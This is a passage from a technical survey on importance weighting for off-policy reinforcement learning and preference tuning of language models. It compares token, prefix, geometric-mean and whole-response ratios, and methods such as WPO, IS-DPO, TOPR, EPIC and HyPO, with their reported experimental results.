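|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | r₁ × … × r_T | the frequency of the complete response | 21,000 |
| Prefix | r₁ × … × r_t | the frequency of the text up to and including the token | 1.7 |
| Token | r_t | the choice of this token, given the text before it | 0.01 |
| Geometric mean | (r₁ × … × r_T)^(1/T) | a small part of the response's frequency, which shrinks with length | 0.00001 |

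**The prefix ratio** leaves out the ratios of later tokens. Given the text so far, their product averages 1, so including them adds variance without changing the average update. Zhang and colleagues prove that the prefix ratio introduces no bias if the advantage depends only on the text up to the current token. In practice, they give every token the same advantage, based on the response's final reward, which also depends on later tokens that the ratio doesn't correct for. The same problem would arise in DPO, where the sigmoid coefficient depends on both complete responses.

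The variance of the prefix ratio still grows exponentially with the token's position, and the standard deviation of its logarithm grows with the square root of the position. A fixed limit on the ratio would therefore rarely affect early tokens but often affect late ones. Zhang and colleagues widen the limits in proportion to that square root. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) instead replaces the product of the earlier tokens' ratios with the smallest of them, which does not accumulate.

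**The token ratio** has a variance that does not depend on length, but it does not correct for how often the policy would have reached this point in the text. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) justifies it as a first-order approximation. If each ratio is 1 + δ_t and every δ_t is very small, then

(1 + δ₁) × … × (1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + … + δ_T

With 200 tokens and δ = −0.0001, both sides are about 0.98. With δ = −0.05, the left side is 0.000035 and the right side is −9, which is impossible because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

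**The geometric mean** comes from *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO, 2025). GSPO takes the T-th root of the exact weight so that a few tokens cannot cause large swings and responses of different lengths have weights in the same range. This is the flattening described earlier, (π/μ)^η, with η = 1/T. As *ReSPO* (2026) explains, the correction therefore becomes weaker as responses get longer. If every token has a ratio of 0.95, the exact weight is 0.60 for 10 tokens and 0.000035 for 200, but the geometric mean is 0.95 for both.

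The last two ratios thus have low variance but lose most of the correction that rarely generated responses need. For the 200-token response, the token ratio and the geometric mean are both 0.95, so either one reduces its implicit weight only from about 28,500 to 27,100.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The experiments below are all easier cases than preference tuning on third-party data, because the training system generates the responses itself, usually with a recent copy of the policy. It can record the probability of every token, so μ is known, and the policy has usually had little time to move away from μ.

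*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that whole-response ratios could become very large during training, especially for long responses, and that this made training unstable and reduced the model's final performance.

#### Exact weights in practice

Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a larger mismatch, in which the model sees hints while generating training responses but later has to work without them. The training framework they used limits the logarithm of a response's weight to 20, which allows weights up to 485 million. Their preliminary runs often reached that limit.

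They also ran a small simulation in which the policy initially gave the best responses about 60% of the time, while the distribution that supplied the samples gave them about 0.003% of the time. The exact weight of such a response is about 20,000. With 16 samples per batch, initially only about one batch in 2,100 would contain one of these responses, and in that batch it would contribute about 2,100 times what the best responses should contribute on average.

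More than 80% of the runs with exact weights failed to reach a reward of 0.9. With 256 samples per batch, 5.5% failed. The runs that sampled from the current policy all reached 0.9 at every batch size, even though both methods make the same update on average.

Kim and Barke reduce the variance by generating a batch of responses in parallel. When the weights of the unfinished responses become too uneven, their method copies those with high weights, drops many with low weights and resets all the weights to their mean. Under some assumptions, the variance then grows additively with length instead of exponentially. The method requires control over generation, so it cannot be applied to an existing dataset.

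#### Removing the limits on token ratios

Token ratios can also destabilize training. GRPO normally prevents this with clipping, which drops the gradients of some tokens. When *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* removed clipping, the gradient norm rose to 20,179% of its baseline (the 200-fold rise mentioned earlier) and the gradient's direction turned by about 51 degrees. This angle is averaged over the 128 main directions of each layer's gradient, where 0 degrees means identical directions and 90 means perpendicular ones.

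That angle was measured from the clipped gradient, which had almost the same norm as the on-policy gradient but pointed about 47 degrees away from it. Clipping therefore controlled the size of the update without recovering its direction. A related method, CISPO, caps the token ratio but keeps the token's gradient. Its gradient norm was 3,273% of the clipped gradient's, and its direction differed from the clipped gradient's by about 50 degrees.

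Reusing each batch of samples for more updates also lowered accuracy. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows ratios to rise further before clipping, averaged 38.7% on six mathematics benchmarks with 2 updates per batch and 36.0% with 16. With wider limits for groups of tokens whose ratios varied more, accuracy fell less, from 39.9% to 38.7%.

#### Clipping on the prefix

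Two papers from October 2026 tried different ways to reuse old samples without whole-response weights. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, set limits on the prefix ratio R using the quantity

R − 1 − log R

Its average over the data is the KL divergence of μ from the policy for text up to that point, in the opposite direction to L. The limit on this quantity grows in proportion to the token's position. For example, if a typical token has a probability of 0.8, the upper limit on R is about 1.07 at the first token and 1.9 at the hundredth.

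Li and colleagues derive the prefix ratio as the exact weight, but they weight gradients by its t-th root, a geometric mean over the prefix, to avoid gradient spikes that depend on length. This weight is biased, though they still use the exact ratio to help decide where to clip.

They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, with eight updates per batch of samples. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions over three runs.

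| Method | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | token | 28.7% |
| GSPO | geometric mean | 32.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | prefix | 34.0% |
| DAPO | token, with a higher upper limit | 35.5% |
| EPIC | geometric mean over the prefix | 39.3% |

DAPO scored higher than Zhang and colleagues' method even though its ratio corrects less, so the choice of limits can matter more than the choice of ratio. For each method, Li and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same four tests, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

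#### Keeping token ratios but changing the advantage

In the other October paper, *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) accept the bias of token ratios. They maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence from a recent frozen copy of the policy. They reduce each token's advantage by β times the sum of log(π/π_frozen) over that token and all later ones.

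At the optimal policy, the reward minus this sum depends only on the text before the token. Using the token ratio as the weight then makes the average update zero, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's next-token choices. This holds whichever older policy wrote the rest of the response. Bai and colleagues prove that, with sufficient overlap and a flexible enough model, no other policy makes the average update zero. At other policies, the update can point in a different direction from the true gradient. Their practical version limits the subtracted terms and rescales the rewards, so the proof does not fully cover it.

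This method had higher average accuracy than GRPO on eight mathematics benchmarks in all seven off-policy settings tested, by up to 2.6 percentage points. The tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With the larger model and samples up to 16 policy versions old, the method scored 48.4%, against 46.1% for GRPO. The two methods performed about equally well with on-policy samples.

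In a separate test on the smaller model, Bai and colleagues replaced the token ratio with the whole-response geometric mean or with no weight at all. Both changes greatly reduced accuracy on new problems. Bai and colleagues did not test the exact product. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GSPO's geometric mean did better than GRPO's token ratio. The two experiments used different models and advantages, so they do not establish which ratio is better in general.

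Token ratios alone did not keep training stable. When Bai and colleagues updated the policy that generated the samples only once every 64 training steps, training accuracy fell sharply at 8 and 32 billion parameters for both CISPO and an unclipped method with token ratios, but not for the method with the KL terms.

#### Third-party preference data

In ordinary reinforcement learning, every weight starts close to 1 and moves away from it as the policy changes. With third-party preference data, the weights can be extreme at the first update, and μ is often unknown. If an estimate of μ were wrong by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 500-token response would be wrong by a factor of about 145.

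## Do truncated or softened weights improve preference tuning?

Softened weights often beat plain DPO by a few percentage points. But softening usually removes most of the correction for μ, and several ablations suggest that the gains come largely from other changes, such as smaller updates on rejected responses that have become unlikely.

### Weighting pairs by the policy's own probability

Weighted preference optimization (WPO), which Zhou and colleagues derived from their resampling argument, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by w(y⁺) × w(y⁻). In the derivation, w(y) is π(y). As Ackermann and colleagues point out, this is the right correction only if μ is uniform.

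In practice, WPO does not use π(y) either. Whole-response probabilities are tiny and vary enormously between pairs, so Zhou and colleagues replace them with the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

w(y) = [π(y₁ | x) × … × π(y_T | x, y_<T)]^(1/T)

In the earlier example of two 500-token responses with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the second response is about 10¹²⁷ times less likely, but its WPO weight is only 1.8 times smaller. WPO therefore favors responses whose individual tokens are typical of the policy, but its weights don't match how often the policy would generate those responses.

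The geometric mean also gives low weights to the policy's own responses when many next tokens are plausible. To correct for this, the default version of WPO divides each token's probability by Σ p(v)² over the vocabulary, which is the average probability of a token drawn from the policy at that point. Zhou and colleagues call this adjustment sampled alignment.

| Next-token probabilities | Token in the data | Plain factor | Factor with sampled alignment |
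|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | the first | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | the third | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| 100 equally likely tokens | any of them | 0.01 | 1 |

The plain factor treats the last two rows alike, but sampled alignment distinguishes a token that is unlikely under the policy from one of many equally good options.

The gradient treats the weight as a constant. Otherwise, the model could lower its loss simply by making both responses in a pair unlikely.

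#### Results on instruction following

Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.01 and five random seeds per setting. The off-policy data were about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs written by other models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Method and data | Mistral | Llama-3 |
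|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| DPO, off-policy | 20.6% ± 0.7 | 28.2% ± 0.5 |
| WPO, off-policy | 24.4% ± 1.4 | 33.8% ± 1.3 |
| DPO, hybrid | 37.9% ± 1.2 | 44.2% ± 1.2 |
| WPO, hybrid | 42.0% ± 1.7 | 45.8% ± 1.3 |

On off-policy data, WPO gained 3.8 points over DPO with Mistral and 5.6 points with Llama-3. With Mistral, the plain geometric mean reached only 22.0%, so most of the gain came from sampled alignment.

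WPO's weights also raised IPO's score from 25.0% to 29.4%. The reported gains for KTO (14.9% to 21.1%) and SimPO (21.5% to 21.9%) are harder to interpret because those baselines were publicly released models rather than new runs with the same setup.

For the hybrid data, the model being trained wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4-turbo wrote a sixth and then scored all six. Switching from off-policy to hybrid data raised plain DPO's score by 17.3 points with Mistral and 16.0 with Llama-3, far more than weighting did. Some of the gain may come from learning GPT-4-turbo's style and preferences, since AlpacaEval 2 compares every answer with one from GPT-4-turbo.

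Zhou and colleagues also ran WPO on purely on-policy data. This worked better than off-policy data for Llama-3 but slightly worse for Mistral, and hybrid data worked best for both. They suggest that Mistral's own responses were of lower quality, so training on them taught the model to imitate mediocre answers.

#### Which response's weight matters?

Weighting each pair by its rejected response alone did about as well as full WPO, which uses the weights of both responses. Weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than WPO in every setting and worse than plain DPO in most.

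This fits the earlier evidence that an unlikely chosen response may contain what the model lacks. But either weight multiplies the whole pair, so a low weight for the rejected response also reduces what the model learns from the chosen one. The experiment shows which pairs to emphasize but, unlike Mouiche and Bahi's gate, does not isolate the effect of lowering the rejected response's probability.

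#### Later tests of WPO

Ackermann and colleagues used WPO as a baseline. In their main results, it scored higher than DPO in only three of six comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.3 points, and lower in the other three, by 0.3 to 3.1 points, although they describe its improvement over DPO as consistent. They used the version of WPO with the plain geometric mean, the only one with public code. Their training pairs also came from the starting model, so there was little initial mismatch for WPO to correct.

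A test on speech gave a similarly mixed result. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained CosyVoice, a model that generates speech as a sequence of tokens, using real recordings as the chosen responses and the model's own outputs as the rejected ones. They measured the word error rate, the percentage of words that a speech recognition program got wrong.

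| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.59 | 29.78 |
| WPO | 4.81 | 25.57 |

DPO and WPO both raised the error rate above the untrained model's 3.87 at both settings. WPO's error rate was slightly lower than DPO's at the small β and slightly higher at the larger one. Two losses that score the chosen and rejected responses separately, APO-zero and NCA, stayed between 3.67 and 3.77 at both settings. These are single estimates, and Vu and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

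The design may have put WPO at a disadvantage. The model wrote the rejected responses, so at first the weights varied mainly with how unlikely each recording was. That resembles the weaker variant in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, in which only the chosen response determines the weight.

The weight also shrinks too late to prevent most of the drop in log-probability. By the end of WPO training at β = 0.01, tokens in the model's original outputs had lost 8.4 nats of log-probability on average. A plain geometric-mean weight would by then be more than 4,000 times smaller than at the start, which would nearly stop any further downward push.

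### Capping the ratio to the reference model

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use a ratio instead of a probability. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

w = min( [π(y⁺) π(y⁻)] / [π_ref(y⁺) π_ref(y⁻)], ε )

This is the truncated form of the exact pair correction if the reference model generated the data. The paper's formula has a maximum where this one has a minimum, but the maximum is probably a misprint. It would raise every weight below ε to ε and leave large weights unlimited, whereas the paper's text describes a cap, and the reported effects of changing ε are those of a cap.

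The argument for the method is about regularization. Near the starting policy, the DPO loss contains a term proportional to the squared difference between the two log-ratios. If the policy generates the responses, minimizing this term has the same effect as the KL penalty in RLHF. With fixed data, this equivalence breaks down as the policy moves away from its starting point. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a problem with four possible actions and found that, at small β, the gradient of the squared term could even point against that of the KL penalty. With importance weights, the two gradients stayed closely aligned.

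#### A brake on likelihood displacement

DPO's sigmoid coefficient depends on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability, while the weight depends on their sum. In the following three cases, the log-probability gap between the responses has grown by 10. The coefficients assume β = 0.1, and the cap is e, or about 2.7.

| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Sigmoid coefficient | Exact weight | Capped weight |
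|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | −20 | 0.27 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| +15 | +5 | 0.27 | 485 million | 2.7 |

In the second case, both responses have become much less likely, as in likelihood displacement. Plain DPO still updates on the pair with a coefficient of 0.27, while IS-DPO gives it effectively no weight.

The summarization results are consistent with this. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B for two epochs on Reddit posts, using a separate reward model as the judge in both training and testing. At β = 0.01, most rival methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then declined as the policy drifted further from the reference model. IS-DPO kept improving or leveled off, and its best win rate was about 92%, with a cap of e.

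At β = 0.01, IS-DPO stopped drifting from the reference model at a square-root KL divergence of about 5.5, or a KL divergence of about 30 nats. By the e^L rule, estimating an average under that policy would take about 10¹³ responses from the reference model, and estimating an average over pairs of responses would take far more. At that divergence, training on the weighted data could no longer approximate on-policy training.

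Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. The average ratio π/π_ref fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs contributed to the updates. Because exact weights should average 1, the falling average suggests that the sample is missing responses that training has made more likely.

#### When another model wrote the data

The assumption that μ equals π_ref fails for UltraFeedback. As with Cho's weights, every pair there has a weight of 1 at the first update, so the initial implicit weights remain uncorrected. IS-DPO still raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 5.81% to 6.33%, though χPO, which penalizes leaving the reference model more strongly, reached 6.85%. On Anthropic-HH, IS-DPO won 74.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 71.1% for DPO, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.6 over three seeds. These modest gains are consistent with the weights limiting drift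 from the reference model, an effect that does not require the reference model to have written the data.

### Nearly flat weights for the reward model

Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weights to the reward model instead of the policy. Their starting model generates the pairs, so they know μ. They fit a reward model and train the policy on it for 100,000 samples with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. They then refit the reward model, weighting each old pair by how likely the current policy is to generate it. The policy continues training on the new reward model, and the cycle can repeat.

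Their theory supports keeping weights small, because its bound on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest possible weight. Part of the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, so keeping that part equally small takes 100 times as many pairs with weights of up to 10 as with weights of up to 1.

In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, the first reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, and ordinary training stalled. Refitting the reward model with exact weights led to a nearly optimal policy after three rounds.

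For language models, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights to

w = [π_pair / (0.9 μ_pair + 0.1 π_pair)]^0.001

where μ_pair and π_pair are the products of the two responses' probabilities. The mixture in the denominator limits the ratio to 10, and 10^0.001 is 1.002, so no weight can exceed that. Small weights are nearly flat too. If a pair has 212 tokens in total and each is half as likely under the current policy as under μ, the exact weight is about 10⁻⁶⁴ and the flattened weight is about 0.86.

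They compare the exponent to taking a geometric mean over responses of 106 tokens, the maximum in their chatbot experiment. But that would require an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, which is nine times as large as the one they used.

#### How much do the weights contribute?

On summarization with Pythia-1B, the full method won 71.4% of comparisons with the reference summaries using two stages and 73.6% using three, compared with 62.9% for PPO, averaged over three seeds. It took 19% longer to run than PPO. But each new stage also resets part of the training state and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting model. An ablation with one seed separates the effects of some of these changes.

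| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference alone gave 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the two-stage method gained over PPO. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds, since the two-stage method had a standard deviation of 2.9 points in the main experiment. Changing only the KL reference scored 4.2 points below the three-stage method. This gap is larger, but it combines the effect of the weights with the effect of fitting a new reward model, whose errors the policy has not yet learned to exploit.

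A sweep over exponents does not settle whether softened weights help. Excluding the mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no clear trend. All four beat PPO's 64.4%. The sweep did not include an exponent of 0, which would have been the most informative test because it refits the reward model with equal weights and changes nothing else.

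### Treating good and bad responses differently

WPO, IS-DPO and the reward-model method each apply one weight to both responses in a pair. A weight that depends on whether a response is good or bad can keep the large updates from rare good responses while shrinking those from rare bad ones.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) do this in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* for responses with a reward of 1 if correct and −1 if incorrect. Their method, TOPR, gives correct responses a correction weight of 1, as in supervised fine-tuning, and incorrect ones a weight of min(π/μ, 1). The effective weights for the three responses used earlier are as follows:

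| Response | π/μ | Effective weight if correct | Effective weight if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.02 | 50 | 1 |

If C is correct, it keeps its full implicit weight and the model learns it quickly, but if it is incorrect, it counts only as much as it would under on-policy sampling.

Le Roux and colleagues prove that the weight for incorrect responses must be able to fall to zero. If the weight has any positive minimum, the model can improve its objective without limit by making an incorrect response ever less likely. This objective lacks the sigmoid that eventually slows DPO.

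They trained Llama 3 8B on its own solutions to grade-school math problems, labeled by an automatic checker. Without weights, training went well at first but then collapsed, and the model produced mostly malformed solutions. DPO did better but was still much worse than TOPR. Training on only the correct solutions was stable but also clearly worse than TOPR.

#### Is truncation necessary?

In the default setup, exact importance weights did as well as TOPR, despite the high variance of whole-response weights. The training code also clipped gradients, which kept the updates small as the policy moved away from the data and the gradient norm grew. Each GPU processed only one example at a time, so clipping a batch came close to capping the weights of individual examples.

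When Le Roux and colleagues raised the clipping threshold from 1 to 100 and used data with 60% incorrect solutions, training with exact weights increased the model's share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%. TOPR's results were also worse in this setting, but it still improved on the starting model.

TOPR's special treatment of correct responses mattered less consistently. Ordinary truncation instead applies min(π/μ, 1) to all responses. When correct solutions had little total influence, TOPR could recover from an early drop in their probability, but ordinary truncation could not. When correct solutions had more influence, the two methods performed nearly equally, and ordinary truncation reached a slightly higher peak.

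The balance between correct and incorrect solutions had a large effect of its own. TOPR worked best when correct solutions made up about 10% to 20% of the total weight. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, subtracting 0.8 from every reward brings the share to 10%, because correct solutions then count 0.2 and incorrect ones −1.8. A method that changes the weights can therefore help or hurt just by shifting this balance.

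#### Weights from a predicted future policy

The late reaction of WPO's weight suggests another change, which is to reduce a response's weight before its probability has fallen. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, start from a method that multiplies the reward of each response by its geometric-mean probability, like the plain version of WPO but without pairs. They then compute this probability under a predicted future policy:

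π_future ∝ π^(1+λ) / π_ref^λ

The prediction extrapolates the policy's change since the start of training. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the probability of one has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. With λ = 2, its predicted probability is 0.23, so its weight falls well before its probability under the policy drops that far. Neither version uses μ.

The prediction was fairly accurate. A checkpoint after 5,000 steps had a KL divergence of 12.69 from the policy after 20,000 steps, and extrapolating with λ = 2 reduced this to 0.67.

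The models trained on eight of their own solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| Current-policy weight | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| Future-policy weight | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

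Weighting by the current policy was no better than DPO for two of the three models, but the future-policy weight was better for all three. On 10,000 pairs of solution steps that the model had not written, Qwen3-4B scored 47.3 with the future-policy weight, 44.8 with the current-policy weight and 44.2 with DPO.

Oh and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to a weaker push on incorrect solutions, which share many steps with correct ones. They rely partly on the claim that the gradient of log π grows in proportion to 1/π, which is not true of a softmax. But they also measured the gradients on MATH and found that they were consistently larger for incorrect solutions.

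The ablation with Qwen3-4B only partly supports the attribution. Using the future policy only for incorrect solutions scored 47.9, a gain of 1.6 points over the current-policy weight, compared with 5.5 points when it was used for both correct and incorrect solutions. Using it only for correct solutions made training collapse, with a score of 18.6. Correct solutions were losing probability along with the incorrect ones, so weighting by the predicted future policy cut their weights further and removed the signal that could have restored their probability. The future-policy weight for correct solutions therefore seems to help only once something else has stopped their decline. TOPR avoids this problem by never reducing the weight of a correct response.

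Halving the penalty for every incorrect solution did not have the same effect. It gave 45.1, slightly below the result with the current-policy weight. Adding a KL penalty gave 48.4.

### Combining weights with a preference model

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) explains that doubly robust estimation also works for training objectives. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to one from the reference model. The method first estimates this probability with a preference model, then corrects the estimate using the preference model's importance-weighted errors on the labeled pairs. If the reference model's probabilities are unknown, the method uses estimates of them.

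In the medical example, the outcome model was good, so the weights multiplied only small errors. Preference labels are noisier because each one records a single yes-or-no choice. If a judge prefers the first response 70% of the time, even a perfect preference model is off by 0.3 or 0.7 on every label, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.46.

With long responses, this noise can make the estimate too imprecise to use. In the earlier two-token example, 1,000-token responses had an average squared weight of 21,000. If errors of this size were unrelated to the weights, an estimate from 60,000 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, even with a perfect preference model. The weights would still need truncation, which would make the estimate depend on the preference model again.

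### Avoiding weights when μ is unknown

Truncation and flattening make extreme weights usable, but they do not recover μ when it is unknown. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that earlier methods with guarantees also rely on μ. χPO assumes that the reference model generated the data, and the guarantee for DPO with an added supervised loss requires a known policy that the data cover well.

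Their own method, PEPO, uses no importance weights. It splits the preference data into several parts and trains a small add-on to the model on each part with a variant of DPO. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these models assigns, after an adjustment that makes the models comparable. For example, if one model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the lowest values without the adjustment are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.83, 0.17 and 0, so C is excluded because the first model gives it a probability of 0.

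Models trained on different parts of the data are more likely to disagree about a response when the data contain little information about it, so their disagreement serves as a proxy for poor coverage. Barla and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the resulting policy is competitive with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. Plain DPO has no such guarantee. The proof applies to a finite table of prompts and responses, without the parameter sharing of a neural network.

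In the reported experiments, PEPO consistently improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Its main drawback is that generating each answer requires probabilities from all the models. An exact version draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, repeating until it accepts one. In the example, it would accept 60% of draws. With long responses, small differences between the models compound as importance weights do, and acceptance can become very rare. PEPO can instead combine the models' probabilities one token at a time, which is faster but only approximates the policy in the proof.

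## Does sampling from the current model remove the problem?

Sampling from the current model removes the implicit weight, but only at the moment of sampling. When μ equals π, every response and every pair has an effective weight of 1, so there is no need to know μ, estimate a ratio or choose a cap. In the earlier example, response C would make up 1% of the training samples instead of half.

After the next update, the samples come from an older policy, and a response's effective weight becomes π_old/π. If training has made each token of a 500-token response 1% less likely, that weight is already about 150. Even with fresh samples, unlikely tokens still produce the largest gradients, and similar chosen and rejected responses can still cause likelihood displacement, as they did in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, where the model had written all of the harmful pairs itself.

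Online DPO usually samples pairs from the current policy but differentiates only the loss on each pair. It therefore omits the second term of Cho's gradient, which accounts for the policy's influence on which pairs it draws. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, show that for a related loss this omission does not change the optimum. The loss in their method, AGRO, is the variance of

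r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

over the responses to a prompt. By the equation behind DPO, this variance is zero at the optimal policy. The gradient again has two terms, and following only the first leads to the same optimum as following both. The first term is also proportional to the ordinary RLHF gradient.

In principle, AGRO does not need on-policy samples, because its loss has the same optimum for any sampling distribution μ that gives positive probability to every response the reference model can produce. In a small test with off-policy samples, AGRO converged to the optimal policy, while an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty generally did not. The condition on μ is a coverage requirement, which a finite set of samples from the current policy can also fail to meet.

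### Good responses that the policy rarely produces

A response that is never sampled contributes nothing to training, even with an effective weight of 1. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question once in a million attempts. With eight samples per round, that answer would appear about once in 125,000 rounds, whereas an off-policy dataset can include it directly.

On-policy training can still reach rare responses if it can approach them gradually. Suppose the lengths of a model's responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and shorter responses earn a higher reward. At first, only 0.13% of responses have fewer than 50 tokens. If each round of training lowers the mean by 25 tokens, 16% of responses are that short after four rounds. This works because the reward rises a little each time the responses get a little shorter, but there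 are no such intermediate steps when the model has to learn an isolated fact.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the gradual case with rewards that depend on length. They trained a reward model on preference pairs and then ran PPO with 64 responses per update. They drew between 64 and 256 responses at a time to vary how fresh the samples were. With 256, the policy has been updated three times before it trains on the last 64.

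| Scenario | Best response | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| Min Length | as short as possible, which the reference model rarely produces | faster learning and shorter responses |
| Mode Length | about 203 tokens, the average in the dataset | almost none |
| Skew Length | as short as possible, with preference data much shorter than the reference model's responses | faster learning, with larger differences than in Min Length |

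Two other algorithms showed the same pattern. On-policy DPO, which used the reward model to label the policy's own samples, learned faster than offline DPO and reached better solutions in the Min Length and Skew Length scenarios. In the Mode Length scenario, all methods did about equally well.

On-policy sampling therefore helped most when the best responses were rare, even though it gives rare responses less weight than off-policy data can. Each round reinforced the better of the responses the policy could already produce, which made even better ones more likely in the next round. The length rewards suit this process unusually well because every small step toward the optimum raises the reward. But fresher samples also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic preference task.

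### What coverage do offline and online methods need?

Kim and colleagues show that a policy can minimize the DPO loss while giving almost any probability to responses outside the data. Suppose the possible responses are A, B and C, the data contain only B and C, and the loss is lowest when B is twice as likely as C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 90%, 6.7% and 3.3% then has the same loss as one that gives them 10%, 60% and 30%.

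Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used this gap to separate what offline and online methods require. They assume that the reference model generated the data and define two kinds of coverage:

- Global coverage means that π(y)/π_ref(y) never exceeds a constant C_global, for any response and any policy.
- Local coverage requires such a limit, C_local, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most some value ε.

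Let J be the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the shortfall from the best possible J is at most

- C_global × √(error of the implicit reward) for DPO
- C_local × √(error of the reward model) for online RLHF

Both errors are squared errors averaged over the reference model's responses. C_local is never larger than C_global, so the guarantee for RLHF is at least as good when the errors are equal.

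RLHF needs only local coverage because its KL penalty is computed on samples from the current policy. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, no policy can beat the reference model's average score by more than 2R. The reference model's KL penalty is zero, so a policy that optimizes the penalized objective can't have a KL divergence above 2R/β, which is the value of ε.

DPO has no such limit. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference model never gives the third, and the DPO policy's implicit rewards for the first two are 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, each of those two responses has only e^−0.1, or about 90%, of its optimal probability, and the third gets the remaining 10%. The KL divergence is infinite, although the implicit rewards are almost correct on all the data. A method that samples from the policy would soon draw the third response and penalize it.

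The proof for RLHF depends on R, the limit on the reward model's scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unlimited scores could fail in the same example. So the theory shows only that online sampling keeps the policy from drifting to the third response unnoticed, not that it discovers how good that response is.

The constants are also too large to predict results for real models. A softmax never gives a response zero probability, so C_global is finite, but for long responses it can exceed 10¹⁰⁰. C_local can be as large as exp(ε/π(y)). If R = 1 and β = 0.1, then ε is 20, and for a response that the policy gives half the time, this limit is e⁴⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁷.

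#### Online samples without labels

Song and colleagues tested their explanation with HyPO, which trains on the usual offline pairs with DPO but also samples from the current policy to estimate and penalize the KL divergence. These samples need no labels or reward model. The table gives results for summarizing Reddit posts, averaged over three seeds, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
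|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The gain for the smaller model is less certain, because each win rate has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 26.0% before training on UltraFeedback, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO.

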